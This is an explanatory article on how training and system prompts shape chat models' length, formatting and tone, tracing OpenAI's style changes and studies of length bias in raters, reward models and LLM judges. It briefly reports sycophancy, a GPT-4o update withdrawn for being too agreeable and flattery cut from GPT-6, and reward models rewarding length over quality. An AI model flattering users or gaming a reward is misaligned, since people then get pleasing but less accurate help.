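# Naturalness, conversational style and brevity as goals in training chat models

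## What is a chat model's style, and how does training set it?

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that writes replies to people's messages. It is built on a large language model, a neural network that has learned to continue text. Further training turns that network into an assistant with a particular manner, or style. Style covers how long the model's replies are, how they look on the page, what comes first in them, and how warm or formal they sound. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) similarly counts tone, personality and response length as parts of a model's behaviour.

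Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, developers have moved from long, heavily formatted answers towards shorter and more conversational ones. A model's style comes from the text it learned to imitate, the answers that earned high scores in training, and the instructions it receives when someone uses it, so a developer who wants a different style has to change at least one of these.

### From continuing text to answering questions

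Training starts with next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Most of the training text comes from the web.

A model has no settled style after pretraining, because it continues documents and does not answer anybody. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training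 a Llama 3.1 model further, answered the same prompt in two sentences, with the president's name and his dates in office.

Everything that happens between those two replies is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts, obtain a good answer to each, and continue next-token prediction on the answers. A template marks which text belongs to the user and which to the assistant, so the model learns where its own turn begins and where to stop. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of 40 contractors supplied the human data, and the fine-tuning set held about 13,000 prompts. Tülu 3 used about a million examples, which Lambert reports came mainly from other models, including GPT-4o. A model fine-tuned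 on such answers imitates their habits as well as their facts, so one model's mannerisms can pass into the next.

### Learning from comparisons

An example answer shows one acceptable reply, but not which of two acceptable replies is better, and most questions of style are of that kind. Developers therefore collect preference data, which record which of two answers to the same prompt a person or a model judged better. Preference training normally follows supervised fine-tuning, an order that *Value Drifts* (2025) attributes to stability and better overall performance. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) lists style alongside helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty among the things developers steer this way. Lambert describes the whole stage as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify.

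People cannot grade every answer that a model writes during training. Developers instead train a reward model, which gives any answer a score and so stands in for the human judges. For InstructGPT it learned from contractors' rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. The link between scores and human choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

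$A$ and $B$ are two answers to the same prompt, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are their scores. The sigmoid function, $\sigma$, turns any number into a probability, and $e$ is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives $A$ a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so a single score means nothing on its own. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers that judges chose have a high probability of beating the ones they rejected.

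The formula has no term for quality. If the judges tended to pick answers with bullet points, bullet points will raise the score, whether or not they helped anyone. Length will also raise it if the judges had a length bias, meaning they preferred longer answers even when quality was equal.

The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The aim is to find the model $\pi$ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

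$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is the model's answer to it. $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives that answer, $r(x,y)$ is the answer's score, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and answers, so the first term is the expected reward. In the second term, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, a frozen copy from the end of supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's and is zero when they are the same. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made an answer 7.4 times as likely as it was, the penalty for that answer is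 0.1 times the natural logarithm of 7.4, or about 0.2 points. The change improves the objective only if the reward rises by more than that.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the second term. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, so its scores become unreliable when the chat model's answers differ too much from those. Without the second term, the chat model may also collapse into giving one kind of high-scoring answer every time. Both reasons apply to style, because a style that judges slightly prefer gets a slightly higher score, and optimization can turn that small advantage into a habit that appears in every reply.

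The same paper introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference data without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the RLHF objective and work out the best possible $\pi$ for any given reward. They then rearrange the equation to express the reward as $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. Developers can therefore train the model directly on pairs of answers. Training makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it adjusts the model most on pairs it currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO is much simpler to implement than RLHF, but the judges' tastes shape the model in the same way.

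Lambert illustrates the effect with two answers to the question of what RLHF is, both from 70-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3. The version with only supervised fine-tuning wrote four paragraphs of ordinary prose. The version with DPO on top gave much the same information in five numbered points with bold labels, a bulleted list of applications, four numbered challenges and a closing paragraph. Its answer was longer even though the developers had used a length-controlled variant of DPO. This is one pair of answers, picked for illustration, but Lambert describes the added length and structure as typical of the method.

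These stages are still in use. *WildTrace* (2026) names supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three main parts of a modern recipe. Much of the reinforcement learning now rewards answers that a program can check, such as sums or code that passes its tests. Many developers also train several specialist models and then merge their skills into one model. Developers of the leading models do not publish their full recipes, so outsiders learn about the order and weight of the stages mostly from open projects.

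Researchers disagree about how much post-training changes beyond a model's style. *LIMA*, a well-known paper, proposed that a model acquires nearly all of its knowledge before post-training, which then teaches it little more than which format to use with people. Lambert accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model's style substantially, but rejects the rest of the claim because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raises scores on a wide range of reasoning tests. It is less clear whether a developer can change a model's style without affecting its competence, because some stylistic habits, such as working through a problem in steps, also help the model get the answer right.

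### The system prompt

The model's weights stay fixed after training, but its style can still vary with the system prompt. This prompt contains standing instructions that the developer, or a business building a product on the model, places before the conversation. The prompt may include the date or correct a bad habit. Lambert's example is an instruction to be a friendly chatbot that always talks like a pirate.

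Most people never write such instructions, so the defaults matter. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority and puts as many as possible at the lowest level, where even a hint from the user overrides them. One of its examples is a request for code that doesn't say whether the reply should explain the code or just deliver it. Written defaults make the outcome more predictable than leaving the model to work it out each time. They are only a target, though, and OpenAI admitted in the same document that its models in service did not yet fully match it. The company has since revised the text, most recently on 18 August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

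### Differences that people run together

In OpenAI's 2024 draft of the Model Spec, a single setting turned on both Markdown formatting (headings, bullets, bold type) and a chatty style. The February 2025 version covered conversational manner and formatting under separate headings. Separating the two makes sense, and there are several similar distinctions.

Suppose someone asks a chat model, "Can I freeze cooked rice?" A plain answer would be:

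> Yes. Cool it within an hour, freeze it in a sealed bag, and reheat it until it steams.

A roundabout one:

> Rice is a staple in many kitchens, and leftovers raise a lot of questions. Freezing generally works.

And a warm one:

> Yes, and future you will be grateful! Cool the rice within an hour, because some bacteria survive cooking and can leave a toxin that reheating does not destroy. Then freeze it in a sealed bag, and reheat it until it steams.

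The roundabout answer is the shortest of the three, at 17 words, but also the most padded, because its first sentence adds no information. Length is the number of words or tokens, whereas verbosity is text beyond what the question needs, so verbosity depends on who is asking. The warm answer has 41 words, most of them useful to someone who might leave the pan out overnight. A cook who already knows about the toxin doesn't need the explanation.

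Brevity and directness are also separate qualities. A direct answer gives the reply first, without preamble, restatement or unneeded caveats. The warm answer is direct but fairly long, while the roundabout one is brief but delays its reply. Developers can work on directness by itself. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reported a more measured tone and answers that put the most important information first. The second change concerns order rather than length.

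Formatting is separate from wording. Splitting the warm answer into a bold heading and three bullets would make it look like a different kind of reply, even with every word unchanged. Tone is also separate from content, at least in principle. Without "and future you will be grateful", the advice on rice stays exactly the same. In practice, tone and content tend to change together. Lambert contrasts a blunt and a supportive reply to someone who is panicking about a presentation, and the supportive one also gives different advice (one practice run and a couple of main points, then rest). A reader may prefer it for its kindness or for its better plan, and a simple vote between the two replies cannot show which.

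Finally, the visible answer may be only a small part of what the model wrote. Some models first write out their reasoning in a chain of thought, which OpenAI hides from users except perhaps in summary. An 18-word reply about rice might follow several hundred words of reasoning. Shortening the reply saves the reader time but doesn't necessarily reduce computing time, and cutting the reasoning is a separate change with different risks.

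### Three meanings of "what people want"

Developers usually justify a change of style by saying that people want it. This can mean that people pick it in quick comparisons. Preference data record these choices, which come from a particular group of people, and RLHF and DPO train models towards them. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method fits a model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. Contractors who had supplied no training data liked the results about as much, which is some reassurance, although Ouyang and colleagues call for more work on broader groups of users. Lambert also notes that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who are judging quickly.

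It can also mean the style people say they want, in a survey or by writing "keep it short" in their settings. Or it can mean the answer they would endorse after using it and seeing how things turned out.

One person can want different rice answers in these three senses. She picks the warm one when she sees them all side by side, but says she likes short replies when asked about her taste in general. Which answer serves her best depends on whether she was about to leave the pan on the stove all night, and she may not know that this matters. Similarly, judges preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was trained from, 85% of the time, but Ouyang and colleagues listed "long hedging answers to simple questions" among its remaining faults.

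The reward in the RLHF formula measures which answer judges prefer in a quick comparison. A stated wish can reach the model through the system prompt or the user's instructions. Neither formula has a term for what serves people on reflection, which affects training only to the extent that judges notice it when they compare two answers or developers find another way to check for it.

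## How has the style of the main chat models changed since 2022?

OpenAI knew before it released ChatGPT in November 2022 that its models could be long-winded, because Ouyang and colleagues had found that fault in InstructGPT earlier that year. OpenAI's dated model update notes are the best source for later changes. They start in July 2024, twenty months after ChatGPT's release, and record a change in style every few months.

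The notes are good evidence of what OpenAI was trying to change, but much weaker evidence of how far it succeeded. OpenAI describes each model by comparison with an earlier one and gives no word counts. It called some version of ChatGPT "more natural" in November 2024, February 2025, January 2026 and May 2026, but those four claims don't show how natural any of the models was.

### GPT-4o: more emoji, then fewer

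In August 2024 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model until GPT-5 became the default a year later. OpenAI said that, based on experiments and feedback, users tended to prefer the new version. It also said it couldn't describe exactly how the answers differed, because measuring and describing changes in a model's behaviour was still a research problem.

OpenAI first used the phrase "more natural" in November 2024 to describe GPT-4o's writing, which it also called more readable and better suited to its audience. This had little to do with brevity, and the same update promised "more thorough responses" about uploaded files. In February 2025 the company said that talking to GPT-4.5 felt more natural. It attributed this to the model's larger size, broader knowledge, better grasp of what users intended and greater "EQ" (emotional intelligence). For ChatGPT's voice mode, naturalness meant intonation,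 pauses and emphasis, including convincing sarcasm.

The clearest reversal in the notes was over emoji. On 29 January 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o was now "a bit more enthusiastic" in its use of emoji, particularly with people who used them. On 27 March, it announced that GPT-4o used fewer emoji and fewer levels of Markdown formatting, and was slightly more concise. OpenAI gave no reason for the first change. It said the second made replies easier to read, less cluttered and more focused, and that it was curious whether users would agree.

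Two further attempts that spring went wrong. In late April OpenAI made GPT-4o more proactive in guiding conversations, and four days later it withdrew its latest update because the model had become too agreeable. In early June the company released a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, to "improve the length" of responses, without saying whether that meant longer or shorter. It withdrew that version within a week, after automated monitoring found an increase in content flags, the warnings that its safety systems raise. OpenAI did not explain why flags increased after a change meant to affect length, and the connection is not obvious.

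### GPT-5.1: style as a setting

OpenAI released two versions of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, Instant for quick replies and Thinking, which reasons longer before it answers. According to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releases ‘warmer, more intelligent’ GPT-5.1 for ChatGPT*, the company called Instant "warmer" and Thinking easier to understand.

The more lasting change was in the settings menu. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches Smarter, More Conversational ChatGPT 5.1* (2025) listed eight styles that users could choose from: Default, Friendly (previously Listener), Efficient (previously Robot), Nerdy, Cynical, and the new Professional, Candid and Quirky. Users could also separately adjust how concise, warm and scannable replies were, so someone could ask for a friendly reply with no bullet points. ChatGPT could offer to update the settings when a user asked for a certain tone in a conversation.

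By January 2026 the menu included a control for emoji, so users could decide for themselves what had been disputed the previous year. The right default was still unsettled, and OpenAI changed it several times over the next few months.

### January to May 2026: chatty, measured, trimmed

The first of these changes came on 22 January 2026, when OpenAI rewrote GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt, which is much quicker than further training, to make the model "more conversational" and better at adapting its tone to the context. On 10 February it updated the model again to put the most important information first, and described the new tone as more measured and grounded. After "warmer" in November and "more conversational" in January, OpenAI was now making the model more restrained, though a reply can be both conversational and measured.

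GPT-5.3 Instant followed on 3 March. OpenAI said it directly addressed users' complaints about tone, relevance and conversational flow, with fewer "unnecessary dead ends", caveats and overly declarative phrases. OpenAI added that such faults don't always show up in benchmarks but do determine whether ChatGPT feels helpful or frustrating. This is a fair point, but it makes the company's claims hard to check, because the main evidence that the faults existed or had gone was the feedback OpenAI received. Deciding what is "unnecessary" also takes judgement, as with the toxin warning in the rice example, and OpenAI gave no rule for telling a needed caveat from an unneeded one.

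Less than two weeks later, OpenAI edited the tone of GPT-5.3 Instant again to remove teaser-style phrases at the ends of replies. On 28 May it announced that GPT-5.5 Instant was easier to read, more natural in everyday conversation and better paced when it helped with practical tasks, "with fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". That update was mainly about style, whereas a March 2025 update had been mostly about coding and following instructions, and OpenAI had mentioned concision as a minor extra.

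OpenAI was also shortening the hidden reasoning in the same period, and it logged those changes separately. On 10 January 2026 it reduced the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had found that users preferred faster responses, and on 3 February it made another small cut. The January change also mistakenly reduced the Extended setting, which is meant for people willing to wait longer for a deeper and more accurate answer. Until OpenAI corrected this on 4 February, those users got less thinking time than they had chosen, and they could not necessarily have noticed it from the length of the replies.

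### The bicycle ride

In July 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol as its flagship model, and in August it retuned the version in ChatGPT for everyday conversation. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) said that 1 billion people use ChatGPT each week and promised them more focused answers. OpenAI said the updated model would match its level of detail to the question, avoid unnecessary formatting, and correct users when simply agreeing with them would not help. To show the difference, it included two models' versions of one short conversation.

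A cyclist in San Francisco asks whether they can ride from the Mission, an inland district, to Ocean Beach after work "without getting soaked". After the first reply, the cyclist adds that they will leave around 5:30. The word counts below exclude the weather widget, a small graphic that ChatGPT placed in one reply.

| | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | 177 words, three bullets | 70 words and a weather widget |
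| Second reply | 166 words, six bullets | 50 words |
| First words | "Probably yes" | "Yes" |
| Wind | Headwind, with gusts of up to about 25 mph | Headwind of 10–20 mph, "potentially stronger gusts" |
| Temperature | Upper 60s °F, falling to the low 60s | "Cooler coastal air" |
| Fog and mist | May leave a cotton shirt clammy | Not mentioned |
| What to wear | Light windbreaker | Light windbreaker |
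| Riding home later | Significantly cooler | Not mentioned |
| The sea | Official hazard statement for high surf and rip currents | Not mentioned |
| Offer of more help | None | To watch the forecast and send an alert |

The whole exchange shrank from 343 words to 120 and lost all nine bullets. The second version kept the verdict and the advice about clothing, and it is easier to use for someone putting on a helmet.

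GPT-5.6 Sol handled the follow-up better than GPT-5.5 Instant. When given the departure time, GPT-5.5 Instant went through rain, temperature and wind again, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol confirmed its answer in one sentence and repeated only the advice about the windbreaker and the wind. Two of OpenAI's reasons for preferring GPT-5.6 Sol are less convincing. OpenAI said that it "answers the real question first", but GPT-5.5 Instant did too, opening with "Probably yes". OpenAI also said that GPT-5.6 Sol identified wind rather than rain as the main issue, but GPT-5.5 Instant had written that the wind was more likely to slow the rider down than get them wet, and its second reply called wind "the bigger factor".

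GPT-5.6 Sol's shorter version also contained padding. GPT-5.5 Instant told the cyclist at least seven times that they would stay dry or that no rain was coming. GPT-5.6 Sol did so five times in about a third as many words, once with the odd phrase "no rain shell needed for precipitation". The offer to watch the forecast, which ended with "Want me to?", made up another 20 of the 70 words in its first reply. In March, OpenAI had said it was cutting back on phrases such as "If you want…". A specific offer is more useful than a teaser, but the cyclist had not asked for this one, and it was longer than the advice on what to wear.

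GPT-5.6 Sol's shorter answer left out the temperature at both ends of the ride, which few people need for a short trip and which the widget may have shown anyway. Omitting the mist mattered more, because the question was about getting wet. GPT-5.5 Instant's answer had included the caveat that the rider could arrive damp without any rain. GPT-5.6 Sol's answer dropped both this caveat and the word "probably", which made it more confident.

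The hardest case is the hazard notice, an official statement about high surf and rip currents that GPT-5.5 Instant included in case the cyclist planned to spend time on the beach. Someone who was only riding there and back didn't need it, but for someone who planned to swim, it mattered more than everything else in the reply, and they might not have thought to ask. The old model put it in the last sentence of a 177-word reply, where a hurried reader could easily have missed it, and did not repeat it in the second reply. A better short answer might have replaced the 20-word offer with a warning about the surf.

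OpenAI chose this example to advertise its product, so it is likely to be a flattering one. The company did not say how many conversations it had considered, or whether each reply was the model's first attempt. The two models also gave slightly different figures for the wind, and readers cannot check which was right. OpenAI separately claimed fewer factual errors based on an internal test, which nobody outside the company had verified when The Decoder reported the claim. GPT-5.5 Instant, which gave the long, bullet-heavy reply in this August example, was the model OpenAI had announced ten weeks earlier as less prone to such replies.

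### GPT-6: more formatting, then less text

Chat models had seemed to be getting fairly steadily briefer, but the next generation at first went the other way. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, tends towards detailed and formatted responses. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* quotes OpenAI's guide for developers, in which the company says that the model "tends to use lists, tables and Markdown" so that readers can scan its answers. For developers who wanted ordinary prose, OpenAI supplied a sample instruction that asks for clear, concise paragraphs and keeps lists for parallel or sequential items.

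OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe "Intelligent UI", which came with GPT-6 on 7 October. It lets ChatGPT build a reply out of text, diagrams, side-by-side comparisons and working tools such as a calculator or a bill splitter. ChatGPT chooses the format and can still answer in plain text. GPT-6 can also start answering while it is still thinking or searching, and add findings later without another prompt.

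Both features make the length of an answer harder to measure. A bill splitter may replace three paragraphs of arithmetic with hardly any words, but the user has to operate it. A reply that arrives in instalments may be short when someone starts reading and long by the time they finish. The widget in the bicycle example was an early and modest case of the same problem, since it may have shown some of the forecast that would otherwise have been written out.

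On 29 October, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, OpenAI updated GPT-6 to shorten its answers again and reduce excessive flattery. The update went to people who use ChatGPT for free, without an account or on the cheap Go plan. For Plus and Pro subscribers it changed only the fallback model, which takes over when they have used up their GPT-6 messages. If the report is right, Plus and Pro subscribers may therefore get longer, more flattering replies than other users who ask the same question.

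The newest models are GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. In its developers' guide, the company describes Astra as "more concise and direct by default than earlier models" and suggests that developers review any instructions to be concise that they wrote for older models. Search Engine Journal notes that OpenAI had said something similar about GPT-5.6. Instructions written to correct a model's default style go out of date whenever that default changes. For example, a business that added "be concise" to its system prompt to restrain GPT-6 Astra will now be giving that instruction to a model that is already brief.

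The guide also describes answers that are too terse. On long tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra can carry abbreviations and jargon from its own reasoning, or from other AI agents it has worked with, into its final answer. Someone who has not followed the work may be unable to understand it. OpenAI suggests asking for a reply that makes sense on its own. It gives similar advice for emails and documents that go to outsiders, who need background that the user already has.

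Models for work and models for conversation were already diverging before that. In its guide to GPT-5.5, OpenAI told developers that conversational products might need explicit instructions about personality, warmth and formatting. The API, which outside companies use to access the models, also has a verbosity setting. The default is medium, and OpenAI's guide recommends starting with low for concise responses.

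ChatGPT has had separate Chat and Work modes, which OpenAI plans to merge in December 2026. TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’* compares their replies to "How are you?" Work mode said in nine words that it was doing well and that it was good to hear from the writer. Chat mode used 24 words and an emoji, joked about the week ahead in AI and asked how he was. The writer thought neither reply was wrong, but only Chat mode's felt to him like the start of a conversation.

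A small group of Pro subscribers has tried the merged version early. One complained on Reddit that ChatGPT had turned into a standard assistant and kept asking whether they would like it to do something further. A few posts from annoyed early users can't show what most people think, but they show that some people find offers of further help unnatural, even though OpenAI included one in its own model answer about the bicycle ride.

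### The written standard

OpenAI also revised its Model Spec, the document that set out how its models were supposed to write. In the February 2025 version, a section called "Be approachable" made a warm, empathetic and helpful manner the default. Another, "Use appropriate style", gave guidance on formatting and delivery, which OpenAI said was meant to make replies clear and usable, whether they were bullet points, code or speech. In September 2025 OpenAI expanded the principles and examples for the model's default personality. In August 2026 it removed advice it considered out of date, which it had written for models without a reasoning stage.

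Then, on 29 October 2026, OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance from its Model Spec. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports the company's reasoning that the right way to answer depends on the user's language, culture and personal habits, so a person's preferences have to be learned from their own feedback and context, not from a general rule. The rest of the document is now based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

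There is a good case for leaving style to the individual. The emoji episode suggests that any single default will annoy somebody, and no document could specify the right amount of formatting for a billion people. But the model still needs a default when it has no context. When someone opens ChatGPT without an account and asks a first question, the model has to choose a length and tone based on one sentence. OpenAI continued to set that default centrally, and it made GPT-6 more concise for everyone on the free plan on the same day it published a document that leaves style to the individual.

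The removal also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether ChatGPT behaves as the company says it should. When the Model Spec described a default style in detail, they could compare ChatGPT's replies with it. A promise to adapt to each user is much vaguer, and outsiders would need to know the user to test it.

OpenAI did keep some firmer rules. The model should treat questions objectively. It may argue from a particular point of view if a user or developer explicitly asks it to, but not merely because it thinks the person wants to hear that view. The model may therefore infer from people's behaviour what manner they like, but not what stance to take. This distinction is sensible but hard to maintain in practice, because a model that has learned that someone likes encouragement will more readily praise their business plan than tell them it will lose money.

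In another example from the new text, a person is comparing job offers. The model may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it. Applying this principle to style conflicts slightly with brevity, because a model that assumes someone likes short answers has to add a sentence to make that assumption visible.

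Opinions differ on how much the revision matters. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compared it to the constitution that Anthropic, a rival developer, uses to guide its models' behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they teach neither the model nor the reader how to handle a difficult case. The surf warning is a difficult case. A model could leave it out to follow the cyclist's intent, because they asked only about staying dry, or include it out of care for the cyclist.

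## Why did chat models become so wordy?

Most of the evidence about wordiness comes from smaller open models. Researchers trained these in the standard way, then changed one part of the training at a time to see what made the answers longer. They traced much of the length to preference data that slightly favour longer answers and to training that magnifies this preference. Models also tend to write more when their uncertainty is high.

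### A slight preference among raters

People who compare answers quickly can mistake length for thoroughness, and preference datasets slightly favor longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the longer answer won 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, a set of comparisons that OpenAI collected from human raters. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, another widely used collection, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, according to *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024).

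The longer answers may simply have been better, so these figures don't prove that raters had a length bias. A reward model can learn to favour length either way.

Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds, so a reward model that fits these raters perfectly gives the longer answer a lead of

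$$r_{\text{long}} - r_{\text{short}} = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$$

The RLHF objective has a known best solution. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rescaling is the same for both answers, so it drops out of their ratio. If the starting model was equally likely to write either answer, the ratio at the optimum is

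$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{long})}{\pi^*(\text{short})} = e^{(\ln 1.5)/\beta} = 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

When $\beta$ is 1, the model writes the longer answer 60% of the time (1.5 to 1), as often as the raters chose it. This rises to 69% (2.25 to 1) when $\beta$ is 0.5, and to 98% (about 58 to 1) when $\beta$ is 0.1.

The effect also compounds. If a third answer is even longer, and raters prefer it to the second by the same 60%, its lead over the shortest is 0.81 points. At $\beta = 0.1$, that lead produces a ratio of more than 3,000 to 1. These exact ratios are unlikely in practice, because real training runs stop short of the optimum and real answers differ in more than length.

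### What the reward models learned

The example assumes a reward model that copies the raters exactly. The ones that Singhal and colleagues trained exaggerated the raters' preference.

They started from models with 7 billion parameters that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. They trained a separate reward model on each of three datasets and used each one for RLHF. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, where upvotes decided which answer counted as better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, with instructions that made one less helpful.

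| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before RLHF, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
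| Average length with length-only reward | 118 | 252 | 98 |

One of the WebGPT questions was why adults don't roll off the bed. Before RLHF, the model answered in one 29-word sentence about muscle memory. Afterwards, it wrote 176 words on muscle control, discomfort, safety, personal choice and medical conditions, and concluded that staying in bed was "mostly a matter of choice and comfort". The second answer covers more topics, but it doesn't seem like a better explanation.

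To find out how much of the higher reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into 20-token length groups and compared rewards before and after RLHF within each group. Higher rewards among answers of similar length would suggest that RLHF had improved the content. On WebGPT, such improvements made up only 2% of the gain, and the rest came from the shift to longer answers. Stack had the largest share of improvements unrelated to length, perhaps because its answers were already close to the maximum length.

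The next experiment did without the learned reward model altogether. In its place, Singhal and colleagues put a formula that looks only at length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $\text{len}(y)$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $L$ is the target length, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly $L$ tokens scores 1 regardless of its content, and the further the length is from $L$, the lower the score. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the starting model. Relative to that baseline, the length formula reproduced three-quarters of the gain from RLHF on WebGPT and all of it on Stack and RLCD.

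A simulated panel of judges running on OpenAI's models gave the verdicts, and Singhal and colleagues warn that the panel may favour length. But such a bias can't be the whole explanation, because longer answers didn't always win. When they kept the longest of eight answers from the WebGPT starting model, these averaged 141 tokens, more than the 118 of the model trained with the length-only reward, yet won only 48% of comparisons. Keeping the longest of eight did little better on RLCD, though it did well on Stack.

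The difference may come from the KL penalty. Repetitive padding would move a model far from its starting point, so Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty led the model to write fuller descriptions instead. When they removed the penalty, the WebGPT answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%. The reward for length seems to have trained the model to elaborate, which the judges preferred to length alone.

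In *A Long Way to Go*, length accounted for most of the reward gain on WebGPT but less than half on Stack. The paper is often cited for a stronger claim. For example, *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, cites it as evidence that most of what RLHF for helpfulness does is make answers longer. The experiments in *A Long Way to Go* also used small models from 2023 and weak reward models. The WebGPT reward model picked the raters' choice only 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

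Singhal and colleagues had each reward model score eight answers to the same question, and compared the scores with the answers' lengths. On WebGPT the correlation was 0.72, which is very high given that the raters chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. The reward models learned almost nothing from most of the comparisons, and were confident mainly about those where the longer answer had won, which helps to explain why their scores depended so much on length. In many of their confident mistakes, they scored the longer answer higher when the raters had chosen the shorter one.

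Two further results show that RLHF doesn't have to lengthen answers. On Stack, the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers didn't win more often than shorter ones. RLHF then produced answers of 148 tokens, compared with the starting model's 203, and these beat the standard RLHF answers 57% of the time. The researchers also trained a reward model for harmlessness, where a short refusal is often the safest reply, and RLHF with that reward didn't make answers longer. But balancing didn't work on every dataset. On WebGPT it left the reward model barely better than chance, and on RLCD the reward's correlation with length hardly fell.

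### Language models as judges

Human comparisons are expensive, so developers often use an LLM judge instead. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito et al., 2023) puts the cost at about five cents a comparison, against 75 cents for a person. In its experiment, a smaller model wrote 100 answers to each of three writing tasks, and GPT-4 compared pairs of them. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, and a win counted only if it chose the same answer both times. It tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when that answer was much longer.

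The longer posts could have been better, so Saito and colleagues also compared GPT-4's choices with those of the human raters in Anthropic's dialogues. GPT-4 usually agreed with the raters when they had chosen the longer answer but often disagreed when they had chosen the shorter one. The researchers measured this bias by subtracting the model's error rate when people preferred the longer answer from its error rate when they preferred the shorter one. The result was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5, where zero would mean that the model matched people equally well in both cases. The raters already tended to prefer longer answers, so replacing them with GPT-4 would have strengthened that preference.

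Later judges vary more in their preference for length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models and found that most still favoured the longer answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the more concise one. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o also marked answers down for filler. When one answer was shorter because material had been cut from it, all five judges chose the complete answer in at least 88% of cases, so even the judges that favoured brevity could detect missing content.

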